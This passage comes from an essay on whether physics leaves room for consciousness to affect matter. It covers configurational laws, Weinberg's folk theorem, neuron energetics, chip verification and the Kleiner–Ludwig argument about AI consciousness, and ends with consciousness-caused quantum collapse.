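The number *C* rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. One version gives a weight of 1 to outcomes in which the gliders survive and 0 to all others. In another, a collision between two gliders must produce a chosen result, however unlikely it was before.

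Suppose there is a 10% chance of a flip, spread equally over those 21 cells. One law gives a weight of 1 to the outcome without a flip, and the other gives a weight of 1 to the single glider.

| Event at time zero | No law about gliders | Law protecting the usual outcome | Law requiring a single glider |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flip | 90% | 96.9% | 0 |
| One of the 6 harmless flips | 2.9% | 3.1% | 0 |
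| One of the 3 flips that lead to a single glider | 1.4% | 0 | 100% |
| One of the other 12 flips | 5.7% | 0 | 0 |

A physicist who studied only empty ether would find that every cell was equally likely to flip, and might reasonably assume the same near gliders. But the physicist could easily discover the protecting law by watching collisions. If the ordinary chances applied near gliders, the physicist would expect about seven flips that changed the outcome in 100 collisions, and the probability of seeing none would be only about 0.06%.

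Kent uses the gliders to represent small physical systems that each have an element of consciousness, such as an experience of blue. Under the protecting law, experiences survive errors in the underlying matter. Under the law that requires a particular result, consciousness has its own rules, which override those of matter when the two conflict. Kent does not regard the models as realistic and does not propose an experiment on real brains.

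The models do show that a hypothesis of strong emergence can be as exact and testable as any other in physics. They also show how much is missing from theories of the brain, because nobody can define a thought in terms of ions and electrons the way we can define a glider by its pattern.

Under the laws about gliders, the chance of a flip depends on which gliders will eventually emerge, which may seem to involve action at a distance or even an influence from the future. Kent replies that the gliders present at time zero result from those present earlier, so the chances could depend on the earlier gliders, and a signal from them would have time to arrive at less than the speed of light. This satisfies relativity. To satisfy Carroll's principle of locality as well, the model would need something in the ether to carry the signal, which Kent leaves to a deeper theory.

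### Weinberg's folk theorem

Carroll expects the real world to be different from Kent's because he thinks any low-energy physics must take the form of an effective field theory. For this he relies on what Weinberg called a "folk theorem". As Carroll presents it, the theorem has four assumptions:

- Quantum mechanics is correct.
- The laws obey special relativity, so they are the same for all observers moving at steady speeds.
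- Widely separated experiments give independent results, a condition physicists call cluster decomposition.
- At low energies, the theory describes things that behave like particles.

In *What is Quantum Field Theory, and What Did We Think It Is?*, Weinberg sketches how the conclusion follows. A physicist can build any quantum quantity, including the energy of interaction, by combining two operations, adding a particle and removing one. Cluster decomposition restricts how these operations can be combined, because experiments on opposite sides of the world must not affect each other's results. Relativity adds a further restriction. If no light signal could pass between two events, observers can disagree about which came first, so the order must not matter. The natural way to ensure this is to combine the operations into fields that interact at single points, and these fields require every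 particle to have an antiparticle.

Weinberg took the phrase "folk theorem" from the physicist Arthur Wightman. *Unified Yet Non-fundamental* (2026), a history of Weinberg's early work, traces the theorem's basis to the 1960s. By then, he was convinced that the true content of quantum field theory lay in a few principles. He put the point more strongly in *On the Development of Effective Field Theory* (2021). He says that if physicists know which particles they are studying and write down every interaction the principles allow, the result "can't be wrong", because it merely puts the principles into practice.

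*Renormalization for Philosophers* (2014) is more cautious, describing the theorem as a result by the informal standards of working physicists, not those of pure mathematics. Weinberg listed several gaps. He did not know how to state the theorem in general, partly because massless particles such as photons cause complications. String theory satisfies his principles without being an ordinary field theory, although it looks like one at low energies. His argument also deals with particles that meet, interact and fly apart. He notes that this picture fails at any finite temperature, because particles cannot get far away without bumping into others, so it fails in a warm brain too.

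In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof in November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). The proof solves the existence half of a Millennium Prize problem but not the other half, the "mass gap". It shows that one realistic kind of field theory can be defined exactly, but it doesn't show that Weinberg's principles always lead to a field theory or that brains obey one.

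Weinberg thinks the gaps weaken the claim that the final theory of nature is a field theory, but not the claim about low energies. Even so, the theorem cannot replace evidence about brains, because an emergentist can question whether its assumptions hold there. Cluster decomposition, for example, concerns widely separated experiments, so a law that connected nerve cells a few centimetres apart, but not brains in different cities, would not obviously violate it. Such a law would, however, conflict with cluster decomposition and relativity together, unless something carried the influence from cell to cell.

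Weinberg's general theory contains every term the principles allow, including terms for interactions that need many particles at once. But each extra field in a term multiplies its effect by about 10⁻¹⁰ at the energies of chemistry. With ten extra fields the factor is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, unless the number in front of the term is enormous.

The folk theorem thus allows physicists to assume only that a few general principles still hold inside a brain, rather than that a long and detailed equation does. That is a safer assumption because the principles have held in every kind of experiment so far, but physicists have tested them on the same kinds of system as the equation.

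### A survey of field theories only

Physicists have another argument for trusting effective field theories, but the philosopher Laura Ruetsche doubts that it proves as much as they think. The argument starts with all the possible Lagrangians built from a given set of fields. A physicist picks any one of them as the theory at some very high energy, then averages over the high-energy waves to find the Lagrangian that gives the same predictions at low energies. In 1984 the physicist Joseph Polchinski found that, within limits, the initial choice hardly affects the result. In a theory with one simple field, almost every Lagrangian ends up very close to one with only three terms. This seems to show that low-energy physics will be simple whatever the deeper physics is.

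Ruetsche (2025), in *A Problem of Scale*, points out that the method depends on an "autonomy-of-scales hope". Physicists start by hoping that some Lagrangian can describe low energies without the details of high ones, then calculate which one does. As part of the calculation, they also multiply quantities by powers of the cutoff so that their units match, which is mathematically convenient. Ruetsche asks whether we can reasonably draw conclusions about the world from what a successful method of calculation requires.

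The thesis *Challenges to Effective Realism* explains a related worry of hers, that the collection of theories might not be comprehensive. Someone who examined every species of bird would learn a great deal about birds, but could not conclude that all animals have feathers. Her earlier paper *Renormalization Group Realism* (2018) argues that this way of defending current physics only forces sceptical doubts to "retreat a level". One can no longer easily doubt which field theory in the collection is right at low energies, but can still doubt that the collection included the right theory.

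Ruetsche writes about particle physics and does not propose new laws for brains, but her point applies to such laws. If a particle's mass depends on the organisation of a whole brain, no Lagrangian built from fields at a single point will describe it. Polchinski's survey therefore does not cover such a law, so its result is not evidence against one. The thesis defends effective theories by appealing both to scientific evidence and to constraints on which theories are possible. Weinberg's folk theorem is the best-known constraint of this kind, so the defence is only as strong as his assumptions.

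*Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (Adlam, 2024) questions whether field theory supports the idea that large things depend entirely on small ones. Physicists can use the laws at short distances to calculate how strong an interaction will be at longer distances. Adlam argues that they can usually do the reverse. For example, they can measure the strength of the strong nuclear force at one scale and predict it at smaller scales, and experiments have confirmed these predictions. She concludes that the mathematics does not require treating the smallest scale as the most fundamental.

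This does not help someone who believes in configurational laws. Adlam writes about distances much smaller than an atom, and she says that a failure of reductionism in her sense would not imply that mental events can't be reduced to physical ones. Also, if a calculation works equally well in both directions, it predicts the same path for an electron in a brain whichever scale one starts from.

Ellis likewise argues that no level is privileged. Since physicists have no tested theory of everything, all the theories they use are effective ones, and he regards each as equally valid at its own level. Carroll can accept most of this, because he needs the Core Theory only to be accurate about electrons and nuclei, even if it doesn't describe the bottom level of reality. A theory of nerve cells can be just as valid and still agree with the Core Theory about how electrons move.

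### How much should improbability count?

If collider data fit the Core Theory equally well with or without an exception for brains, they cannot make the exception less likely. Much of the case against the exception then depends on its prior probability, meaning how likely it was before anyone looked at the relevant evidence. Kent takes configurational laws seriously, but he says scientists generally agree on giving theories with such laws low priors, because explaining wholes through their parts has been very successful and theories that do this tend to be more elegant.

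Carroll's list of demands gives a further reason. The general idea that some law depends on organisation covers a huge number of possible laws, which define S differently and have different effects. Even if the general idea deserved a probability of 1%, each particular law would get only a small share of that 1%.

However, Carroll says that his low expectation rests on "purely physical grounds", leaving aside any reasons that come from consciousness. Anyone who finds those reasons convincing will start with a higher prior. Kent, for instance, wants to avoid accepting, as epiphenomenalists must, that experiences suit behaviour so well by coincidence. If experience affects behaviour, evolution could have made use of it. But Kent admits that this explanation leaves another coincidence, since life had to take a material form to which the laws of consciousness happened to apply.

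Kent also thinks a basic law of consciousness is unlikely to apply to brains and nothing simpler, because brains are too complicated to be the elementary objects of such a law. If he is right, the law should have effects in much smaller systems, where experimenters are more likely to find them. Each small living system found to obey the ordinary laws of physics then makes the law slightly less probable. This evidence doesn't count against a law that applies only to whole human brains, but such a law has a lower prior probability.

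Experiments can make a law probable even if its prior is low. Suppose a configurational law starts with odds of one to a thousand, and an experiment has a 90% chance of showing an effect if the law is true and a 1% chance if it is false. A positive result multiplies the odds by 90, which raises the law's probability to about 8%. A second, independent positive result raises it to about 89%. Someone who started at one in a billion would have good reason to check the apparatus after the first positive result, and would need five independent ones to think the law more likely than not.

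## What measurements of nerve cells and computer chips show

To test for such a law in the brain, an experimenter needs to know how large an effect to expect. Emergentists do not say, but physiology sets a lower limit, because a mind that controls the body has to change whether some nerve cells fire, and biologists know roughly what makes a nerve cell fire. If the smallest effect that could do this were large, someone would probably have noticed it by now.

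### How a nerve impulse works

A nerve cell pumps sodium ions out and potassium ions in. *Mental intervention in quantum scattering of ions without violating conservation laws* (Summhammer, 2024) gives typical concentrations for the axon, the long fibre that carries the cell's signals. Sodium is at 145 millimoles per litre outside and 14 inside, and potassium is at 5 outside and 140 inside. At rest, the membrane lets potassium through more easily than sodium, so some potassium leaks out and leaves the inside about 70 millivolts more negative than the outside.

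Proteins called ion channels act as gates in the membrane. When signals from other cells raise the voltage from −70 to about −55 millivolts, sodium channels open. Sodium rushes in and raises the voltage further, which opens more channels, and within about a millisecond the inside of the cell becomes positive. The sodium channels then become blocked, potassium flows out through its own channels, and the voltage falls again. Each stretch of axon triggers the same sequence in the next, which carries the impulse along the axon.

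Basic physics predicts the range of this swing. Ions of one kind stop flowing overall when the voltage exactly offsets their tendency to spread from high concentration to low:

E = (kT/e) × ln(concentration outside / concentration inside)

Here kT is the typical energy of random heat motion, and kT/e is 26.7 millivolts at body temperature. Summhammer's concentrations give −89 millivolts for potassium and +62 millivolts for sodium, and the voltage stays between these two values during an impulse.

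In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the whole process. They worked on an axon from a squid, which is about half a millimetre thick, wide enough to hold a wire. An electronic circuit held the voltage steady while they measured how much current crossed the membrane. Their main equation is:

C dV/dt = I − g₁m³h(V − E₁) − g₂n⁴(V − E₂) − g₃(V − E₃)

The left side is the membrane's capacity to store charge, C, times the rate at which the voltage V changes. On the right, I is any current from outside, and the other terms are the currents of sodium, potassium and a general leak. Each g is the greatest ease with which that current can flow, and each E is the voltage at which it stops. The numbers m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the gates are open. Each follows an equation of the form:

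dm/dt = α(V)(1 − m) − β(V)m

In this equation, α is the rate at which closed gates open and β is the rate at which open gates close. Both depend on the voltage. At rest, m is about 0.05 and h about 0.6, so m³h is less than 0.0001 and hardly any sodium enters the cell. During an impulse, m³h rises to about a quarter.

### How well the equations predict real cells

Hodgkin and Huxley measured α and β only at fixed voltages, then calculated what an axon should do when its voltage was free to change. The equations produced an impulse of the right shape, travelling at 18.8 metres per second, about 11 per cent slower than the real impulse's 21.2 metres per second.

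This was a success, because nobody had adjusted the equations to fit a travelling impulse. But Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the agreement showed only that they had described the membrane well. They had chosen the formulas for α and β to fit their measurements, not derived them from the laws governing atoms. The axon also came from a dead squid, so there was no mind to act on it.

Cells from the mammalian brain are harder to predict. In 1995 Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same current into cells in slices of rat cortex. The timing of the impulses drifted from one trial to the next when the current was steady, but was repeatable to within about a millisecond when the current fluctuated, as natural input does. In 2006 Renaud Jolivet and colleagues used a simple model to predict such impulses in 24 rat cells. For strongly fluctuating currents, the model predicted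 up to 75 per cent of them to within two milliseconds.

Some of the misses come from errors in the model, and some from noise in the cells, whose responses vary even when the input is the same. Neither experiment suggests a new force. But a model that misses a quarter of the impulses is too inaccurate to rule out an influence that changes one impulse in a thousand, and an experiment on a slice of cortex in a dish doesn't test what happens when a brain makes a decision.

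### The smallest useful push

In 1999 the biologist David Wilson (not the philosopher Wilson who writes on emergence) estimated how strongly a non-physical mind would have to disturb a nerve cell to start or alter an impulse. According to the abstract that Pitts quotes, he considered opening sodium channels directly, making one cell release transmitter, opening channels on the receiving cell, and adjusting the chemicals that make cells more or less responsive. He concluded that every method needs a disturbance well above what quantum uncertainty allows, so a mind that used any of them would break a law such as energy conservation.

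Forcing one sodium channel open at −70 millivolts takes an estimated 0.36 eV. When a channel opens, charged parts of the protein move the equivalent of about 12 electron charges across the membrane. Suppose that half of the channels are open at −40 millivolts. Opening one at −70 then means moving those 12 charges against an extra 30 millivolts, which gives the 0.36 eV.

One channel is not usually enough to make a cell fire. Summhammer calculates that about 1,800 sodium ions entering a four-micrometre length of axon would raise it from rest to threshold. This is probably too low, because the calculation spreads the charges evenly through the fluid on each side of the membrane. In a real cell they gather against the membrane, where opposite charges largely cancel each other's effects. With the usual figure for membrane capacitance, this length of axon needs about 47,000 ions. A single open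 channel lets through roughly 10,000 in a millisecond, so five would be enough. Opening five takes about 2 eV, which is less than the energy of one bond between two carbon atoms.

Charge also drains into the rest of the cell, so a large cell at rest might need hundreds of extra open channels to fire. But cells in a working brain are often already close to threshold, and small cells need very little charge. In 1989 Joseph Lynch and Peter Barry recorded impulses set off by the opening of a single channel in smell-sensing cells from rats.

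A single cell can also affect behaviour. In 2008 Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht trained rats to respond when they felt electrical stimulation of the cortex. The rats could sometimes detect stimulation of one cell, though only slightly better than chance.

A mind could therefore begin to influence behaviour by applying a few electronvolts in the right place. Measuring a cell's total energy would never reveal this, because a single impulse uses more than a hundred million molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, and each molecule supplies about half an electronvolt. Whole-body calorimetry is even less sensitive.

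### Heat and quantum uncertainty

Some defenders of the soul hope to hide its influence within quantum uncertainty. One form of the uncertainty principle relates the spread in a system's energy, ΔE, to the time the system takes to change noticeably, Δt:

ΔE × Δt ≥ ħ/2

The constant ħ is 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ eV seconds. A sodium channel opens in about a tenth of a millisecond, and the smallest possible spread in energy for that time is about 3 × 10⁻¹² eV.

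| Event or limit | Energy in eV |
|---|---|
| Smallest quantum energy spread over a tenth of a millisecond | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| Dragging a packet of transmitter 10 nanometres through water in that time | 0.002 |
| Random heat motion at body temperature (kT) | 0.027 |
| Forcing one sodium channel open in a resting cell | 0.36 |
| One molecule of ATP | 0.5 |
| One complete nerve impulse | More than 5 × 10⁷ |

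Opening the channel takes about a hundred billion times as much energy as this spread. Transmitter comes in packets called vesicles, and the physiologist John Eccles once proposed that the mind moves them. David Wilson found that moving them would also exceed the limit, and Burns explains in *The Action of Consciousness and the Uncertainty Principle* that this is because vesicles are too heavy. Burns's work calls for caution, since she takes it as established that people can move objects by thought, but the arithmetic supports her on this point.

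The neuroscientist Peter Clarke reached a similar conclusion about synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, in *Neuroscience, quantum indeterminism and the Cartesian soul* (2014). He asked whether a fluctuation could alter a chemical bond in a calcium channel and so affect the release of transmitter. Discover's *Could quantum mechanics save the soul?* quotes him as finding an energy spread of 5.2 × 10⁻³⁰ joules, or 3 × 10⁻¹¹ eV, for a time of 10 milliseconds. That energy spread corresponds to 10 microseconds. Over 10 milliseconds it would be a thousand times smaller, which would strengthen his argument.

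Clarke also says that this energy is about 200,000 times too small to disrupt the weakest kind of chemical bond, but that ratio seems too low as well. Such bonds have energies of roughly 0.01 eV, which makes the ratio about 300 million. Clarke correctly puts heat energy at about a billion times the quantum spread, so a ratio of 200,000 would make the bond energy thousands of times smaller than heat energy, and such bonds could hold nothing together.

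Clarke's best argument is about heat. Nerve cells have to work reliably while heat randomly jostles every molecule in them. If the brain could amplify a quantum fluctuation into a decision, it would presumably also amplify the much larger fluctuations from heat.

An isolated system's energy can be uncertain, but if the laws of physics do not change with time, the probabilities of its possible energies do not change either. It is therefore misleading to say, as people sometimes do, that the uncertainty principle lets a system borrow energy briefly. Suppose that a measurement of the system's energy would give 1 eV or 3 eV with equal probability. A mind that raised the chance of 3 eV to 60 per cent would raise the average from 2 to 2.2 eV, which would break conservation of energy. Even a change of a trillionth of an electronvolt would break it, though nobody could detect the change.

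The principle also sets a minimum spread, not a maximum. A warm channel that constantly exchanges energy with the water around it has a far larger spread than 3 × 10⁻¹² eV. Burns openly assumes that consciousness may shift a quantity by at most the minimum uncertainty, but nothing in quantum mechanics supports this assumption.

The estimates by David Wilson and Clarke therefore rule out one proposal, that a soul opens channels or moves vesicles by borrowing energy within that limit. They don't count against interactionists who accept that minds break conservation laws, or emergentists whose configurational law conserves energy. Pitts praises David Wilson for examining the details of the brain but worries that the old conservation objection might be "sneaking back in". David Wilson calculated how large a violation a mind would need, but did not test whether such violations occur. Summhammer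 avoids the energy limit by letting the mind choose among collision outcomes that all conserve energy, which raises separate questions about quantum chance.

### What nobody has measured

No experiment has tracked every force on a nerve cell in a conscious animal. Physiologists can record the voltage inside a single cell of an awake mouse, or use fine probes to detect impulses from thousands of cells at once. But a cell in the cortex receives signals through thousands of synapses. To check that the known laws account for its next impulse, an experimenter would need to know what arrived at each synapse, which channels were open and the cell's chemical state, all to within a millisecond.

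The closest attempt so far covers a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of its wiring, along with the activity of about 75,000 cells that researchers had recorded earlier while the awake mouse watched videos. They tracked the cells' activity by changes in calcium, which lag behind the impulses, and took only a few images a second. The recordings are excellent for learning which cells respond to which pictures, but far too slow and coarse for checking the forces on an ion.

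The dualist web page *Is the Physical Causally Closed?* says there is little or no experimental evidence for conservation inside living bodies, and especially inside brains. Rubner and Atwater's fairly careful measurements show that this is wrong for bodies, but it is largely right for brains at the level of precision that matters. The same lack of evidence weakens an argument by the philosopher Leonard Angel, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Myth of an Afterlife* reports in one line. Angel argues that no soul controls the body because physical formulas are not violated there. His conclusion is reasonable if the premise is true, but nobody has tested the formulas closely enough in a thinking brain.

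Clarke would say that this understates the evidence. In a 2009 article that Pitts quotes, he complains that dualist philosophers read about the psychology of brain damage and ignore the rest of neuroscience. He calls the combined evidence "a truly formidable challenge to substance dualism". Biologists can explain how channels open, how transmitter crosses a synapse and how cells change when an animal learns, and none of these explanations has needed a soul. Clarke thinks the only remotely defensible version of dualism left is one in which a soul acts on the brain just for special purposes such as free will.

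A soul that did all of a person's perceiving, remembering and moving would have left large gaps in the explanations of these abilities, so the absence of such gaps weakens dualism. A version in which the soul does much less is harder to test. If it intervenes in a few cells for a few moments a day, an experimenter who records from a random cell for an hour will almost certainly miss it.

### Could small biases hide in noise?

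A mind might also act on very many cells at once, pushing each only slightly. This looks possible because transmitter release is partly random. At many synapses in the cortex, most arriving impulses release no transmitter.

Suppose that a synapse normally responds to 30 per cent of impulses, and that an intention to move raises this to 30.3 per cent. An experimenter would need about 420,000 impulses with the intention and another 420,000 without it to detect the difference at one synapse with reasonable confidence. At one impulse a second, that is nearly ten days of continuous recording, during which the synapse must not change for any other reason, so in practice nobody would detect the bias.

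Suppose that 1,000 impulses reach each of 10,000 cells during a fiftieth of a second. Without the bias, about 3 million of these 10 million impulses release transmitter, and chance makes that total vary by about 1,450. The bias adds 30,000 releases, roughly 20 times the chance variation. So a bias too small to detect at any one synapse could stand out clearly from chance variation across the brain as a whole.

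This weakens Clarke's point about heat. Heat pushes different molecules in different directions, so its effects tend to average out over many cells, but a bias in one direction adds up. A configurational law that depended on the state of a whole brain might produce such a bias.

However, if experimenters recorded the releases at a million synapses at once, they could detect a bias of this size within seconds. Noise would then be a smaller obstacle than ordinary causes, which also change how readily synapses release transmitter. A person who intends to move has different nerve impulses and brain chemicals from one who does not, and these could easily alter the rate by 1 per cent. To attribute the change to anything else, the experimenters would have to know what the known laws predict for that brain in that state.

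### How engineers check a chip

Engineers have a much better idea of what a computer chip should do, because they designed it. A large chip for artificial intelligence (AI) contains tens of billions of transistors. In its circuits, a low voltage stands for 0 and a high voltage for 1. If the supply is 0.7 volts, a circuit might treat anything below 0.2 volts as a 0 and anything above 0.5 volts as a 1. Each group of transistors that carries out a logical step then outputs a voltage close to 0 or 0.7 volts, even if the voltages it received were slightly off.

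Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious*, describe two stages of checking computer chips. Before manufacture, engineers simulate the design and prove mathematically that parts of it will give the specified results, which is called functional verification. After manufacture, they run test signals through the chip and compare its output with the specification, which is called post-silicon verification.

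Engineers don't test every case at either stage. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and testing a billion pairs a second would take about 10²² years. Engineers rely instead on proofs about the design and on tests chosen to reveal likely faults in the chip.

Some design mistakes do get through. In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium chip gave slightly wrong answers to about one in nine billion random divisions, because five entries were missing from a table inside it. Other errors come from outside the chip. Particles created by cosmic rays in the atmosphere, or emitted by impurities in the chip's packaging, can knock loose enough charge to turn a 1 into a 0. IBM engineers found that memory chips had many more such errors in the mountains than at sea level, and almost none under thick rock.

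A third cause is damage or a slight manufacturing defect that the tests missed. In 2021 Google engineers reported finding a few faulty processor cores among every several thousand machines. Meta's engineers traced missing files to a core that sometimes returned 0 instead of 156 when computing 1.1 to the 53rd power as a whole number. It computed the 52nd power correctly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 processors in 2024, it attributed six interruptions in 54 days to silent errors of this kind, or one per 3.5 million hours of processor time.

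These errors depend on the hardware and its surroundings. A faulty core repeatedly produces the same errors while neighbouring cores run the same program correctly, and the rate of errors from radiation varies with altitude. If consciousness disturbed a chip whenever it ran a certain program, the errors should occur on any machine running that program.

Chips could still work reliably if a weak new force acted on their electrons. A short wire between transistors might carry a charge of about 4,400 electrons when it represents a 1, and removing ten of them would not change what the chip computes. In a nerve cell near its threshold, however, a push on a single channel can determine whether an impulse occurs. The reliability of chips is therefore good evidence against any new law that would strongly disturb electrons in all complex devices, but hardly any evidence against a law with slight effects.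 An emergentist can also say that the law applies only to conscious things and that chips are not conscious.

### If consciousness changes what a system does

Kleiner and Ludwig turn that last reply into an argument about AI. They call consciousness "dynamically relevant" if a conscious system changes over time in a different way from how it would without consciousness. They compare this with the load in a car, which affects how the car corners, whereas the colour of its seats does not. Their argument is:

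1. Verification prevents or suppresses any effect that would change what a processor computes.
2. If consciousness is dynamically relevant and an AI system is conscious, some effect changes what that system computes.
3. AI systems run on verified processors.

Therefore, if consciousness is dynamically relevant, AI systems are not conscious.

Kleiner and Ludwig support the assumption that consciousness makes a difference to what happens by pointing to experiments in which people press a button when they consciously see a picture. If consciousness made no difference to the pressing, scientists could learn nothing about consciousness from it. They accept that consciousness might make no difference, but say that the science of consciousness would then make no sense.

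They also say that dynamical relevance is neutral about what consciousness is, so a physicalist can accept it. This is true of their informal description. If seeing a picture consciously is a physical process in the brain, that process helps to cause the button press. But their formal definition also requires a conscious system to depart from what an underlying physical theory predicts. A physicalist who thinks the Core Theory is right about brains expects no departure from it.

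Kleiner and Ludwig try to bridge this gap with a lemma that holds only if a high-level theory, such as a theory of nerve cells, already makes the same predictions as the most basic theory, which they take to be quantum theory. According to the lemma, if consciousness makes a system depart from the high-level theory, it must also make the system depart from the basic one. Their own car example shows why the two theories' predictions must already match. A simple theory of cars that ignores the load wrongly predicts how a loaded car corners, but a full physical description includes the load and predicts the car's path correctly. The button experiments therefore give a physicalist no reason to think that AI systems cannot be conscious.

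The argument is more relevant to interactionists, and to emergentists who expect ions to move differently in conscious brains, because both groups already believe in a departure from basic physics. They can still question step 2, because the departure might change how electrons move in a chip without ever turning a 0 into a 1. Verification covers only the chip's logical states, and an enormous number of different electron motions produce the same logical states.

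Kleiner and Ludwig anticipate this possibility and define the question to exclude it. They say that people who ask whether an AI system is conscious are asking about its computation, so anything that happens below that level is irrelevant. In their proof, two histories of a chip therefore count as equally conscious if they involve the same computation. An emergentist who thinks that consciousness depends on the physical material has no reason to accept that. On this view, a chip might have experiences that alter its electrons but never its output. Nothing the AI system wrote about its experiences would then be due to them, much as epiphenomenalism implies that what people say about their experiences isn't due to those experiences.

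Step 1 is also less secure than it looks. Manufacturers test single chips with special signals, and these tests would not reveal a new law that took effect only when thousands of chips ran a large AI model together. Chips in use provide better evidence. Each logical step removes small errors as it happens, and engineers can repeat a calculation on other machines and compare every digit, so they would soon notice an influence that often changed the results.

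Kleiner and Ludwig consider whether consciousness could act through the errors that remain. They think it could not, because those errors are mostly random, while the effects of consciousness should be systematic. The defective cores are a partial exception because they can fail in a regular way, but their failures depend on the instruction and the core, and have no apparent connection with anything that might be a thought.

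They also consider chips that work with probabilities. In such chips, consciousness could select particular outcomes as long as the overall chances stayed the same, but they doubt that this is enough freedom. Most AI systems lack even this freedom. When a language model picks its next word at random, it normally uses numbers that a formula generates, and the same starting number always gives the same sequence.

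Kleiner and Ludwig are least sure of their conclusion for quantum computers. Verifying such a machine requires quantum measurements. If consciousness is related to what counts as a measurement, they say, verification might not prevent it from having a systematic effect.

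## Could consciousness cause quantum collapse?

Some physicists and philosophers have proposed that consciousness is what makes something a measurement. On this view, a mind affects matter by making quantum states collapse, without exerting any force. Searches for new forces and particles would not have revealed this influence, because it requires neither.

### A particle, a detector and an observer

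Suppose an electron has an amplitude of 0.6 for being in the left half of a box and 0.8 for being in the right half. A detector's pointer swings to L if the electron is on the left and to R if it is on the right, and Anna then looks at the pointer. Between measurements, quantum states change according to the Schrödinger equation. The equation predicts that Anna would see L if the electron were definitely on the left and R if it were definitely on the right.

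The equation is linear, which means that each part of a superposition changes as it would by itself and keeps its amplitude. The electron in the box therefore leads to this state:

0.6 × (electron left, pointer at L, Anna sees L) + 0.8 × (electron right, pointer at R, Anna sees R)

In *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model*, Okon and Sebastián (2018) follow the same steps for a particle's spin. The final state contains two incompatible perceptions, yet experimenters always see one result. Textbooks deal with this by adding collapse, which leaves only L (36% probability) or only R (64% probability).

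But detectors and observers are made of particles too, so it is unclear why they should cause a change that the equation never produces. This is called the measurement problem. The physicist John Bell argued that notions like "measurement" should not be among the basic terms of a fundamental theory.

Decoherence solves only part of the problem. It hides the interference between the pointer's two positions, but both remain in the state, with the same amplitudes as before.

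### Von Neumann's boundary and Wigner's friend

The mathematician John von Neumann divided a measurement into the observed system, the instrument and the observer. He said one could place the collapse on either side of the instrument. In the example, Anna has a 36% chance of seeing L whether the state collapses at the detector or only when she looks.

Chalmers and McQueen (2021), in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, quote von Neumann's remark that the boundary is "arbitrary to a very large extent", but point out that experiments could in principle locate it. If physicists detected interference between the pointer's two positions, they would know that the detector had not caused collapse. Von Neumann did not clearly say that consciousness causes collapse, but Fritz London and Edmond Bauer came closer to saying so in 1939.

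Wigner made the proposal explicit in 1961. He imagined a friend who makes an observation and later tells him the result. If the Schrödinger equation applied to the friend, the friend would be in a superposition of two experiences until Wigner asked. Wigner thought this absurd, because it would put the friend in a "state of suspended animation". He concluded that conscious beings have a different role in quantum mechanics from inanimate devices, and that the equation describing them cannot be linear.

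### A gap in the case for completeness

Carroll's comparison of energies and his limits on unknown particles support the Core Theory's equation for undisturbed quantum states, but they do not settle when collapse happens.

Chalmers and McQueen think this gap undermines two common objections. Many physicists reject consciousness-caused collapse because it seems to require dualism, while many philosophers reject dualism because they think physics leaves a non-physical mind no causal role. If consciousness causes collapse, physics does leave it one, so neither objection is a reason to reject the two views together.

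Completeness would be false if consciousness were non-physical and triggered collapse under a basic law. Whether the two pointer positions could still interfere would then depend on whether anyone had experienced the result, so physical events and laws alone would not fix the chances of later events. But consciousness might instead be a complex physical property of brains. The law would then be a configurational law about physical things, and completeness could be true.

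Carroll compares collapse in the dualist version to Descartes's pineal gland, since both are supposed to be where mind and body interact. He adds that a wave function, the mathematical description of a quantum state, is still a wave function after it collapses. Someone who thinks physical states cannot account for experience will therefore think the same of collapsed states.

### Why consciousness cannot resist completely

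Chalmers and McQueen suggest that consciousness, or the brain state that goes with it, resists superposition. When Anna looks at the pointer, the superposition spreads to her eyes and then to the early visual areas of her brain. Once it reaches the brain states that go with experience, it collapses. The electron, the pointer and the brain are by then linked in a single state, so they all become definite together.

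In the simplest version, consciousness can never be in a superposition. This version fails because of the quantum Zeno effect, in which frequent measurement stops a system from changing. Suppose a brain, left alone, would pass smoothly from asleep to awake in one second. At first, the amplitude for "awake" grows in proportion to time, so its probability grows with the square of time. If the state collapses after a hundredth of a second, it will almost certainly collapse to "asleep", and the process must start again.

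For the simplest kind of smooth change, ten evenly spaced collapses in that second give the brain a 78% chance of returning to "asleep" every time. With a thousand, the chance is 99.8%. If superpositions of the two states were impossible, the brain would never wake and, as Chalmers and McQueen note, consciousness could not have begun in an unconscious universe.

### Letting collapse happen gradually

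They therefore allow superpositions of conscious states but make them unstable. They adapt a theory by the physicist Philip Pearle, in which collapse resembles a betting game. If one gambler starts with $36 and another with $64, and they bet a dollar at a time on a fair coin until one has everything, the first has a 36% chance of winning. In Pearle's theory, the squared amplitudes in a superposition rise and fall in a similar way until one reaches 1 and the rest reach 0, so the probabilities of the outcomes follow the Born rule.

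Chalmers and McQueen want a superposition of very different experiences to collapse quickly and one of similar experiences to last longer. They compare experiences using integrated information theory, in which Φ is the score for the information a whole carries beyond its parts.

Φ measures only the amount of consciousness. A person who sees a green screen might have the same Φ as when the screen is blue, so a collapse process that depended on Φ alone could leave the person in a superposition of seeing green and seeing blue. Integrated information theory also assigns each state a "Q-shape", a mathematical description of the kind of experience. Chalmers and McQueen base the rate of collapse on the distance between Q-shapes.

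This avoids the Zeno problem but weakens the original reason for the theory. Wigner wanted consciousness to cause collapse because a superposition of experiences seemed absurd, but under the revised theory such superpositions occur. Chalmers and McQueen consider this a significant drawback. Double vision is not an example of such a superposition, because it is a single definite experience that a person can report. They suggest that people do not notice the superpositions because they are brief, combine nearly identical experiences, or give almost all the amplitude to one experience.

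### A test with a quantum computer

Integrated information theory assigns some consciousness to very simple systems, so experiments need not start with a brain. Chalmers and McQueen propose using two units, A and B, that swap their states at each step. The states 10 (A is 1 and B is 0) and 00 (both are 0) have the same Φ but different Q-shapes. A quantum computer could put the pair into a superposition of 10 and 00 and recombine the two parts. Interference would show that the superposition had survived, which would count against rapid collapse.

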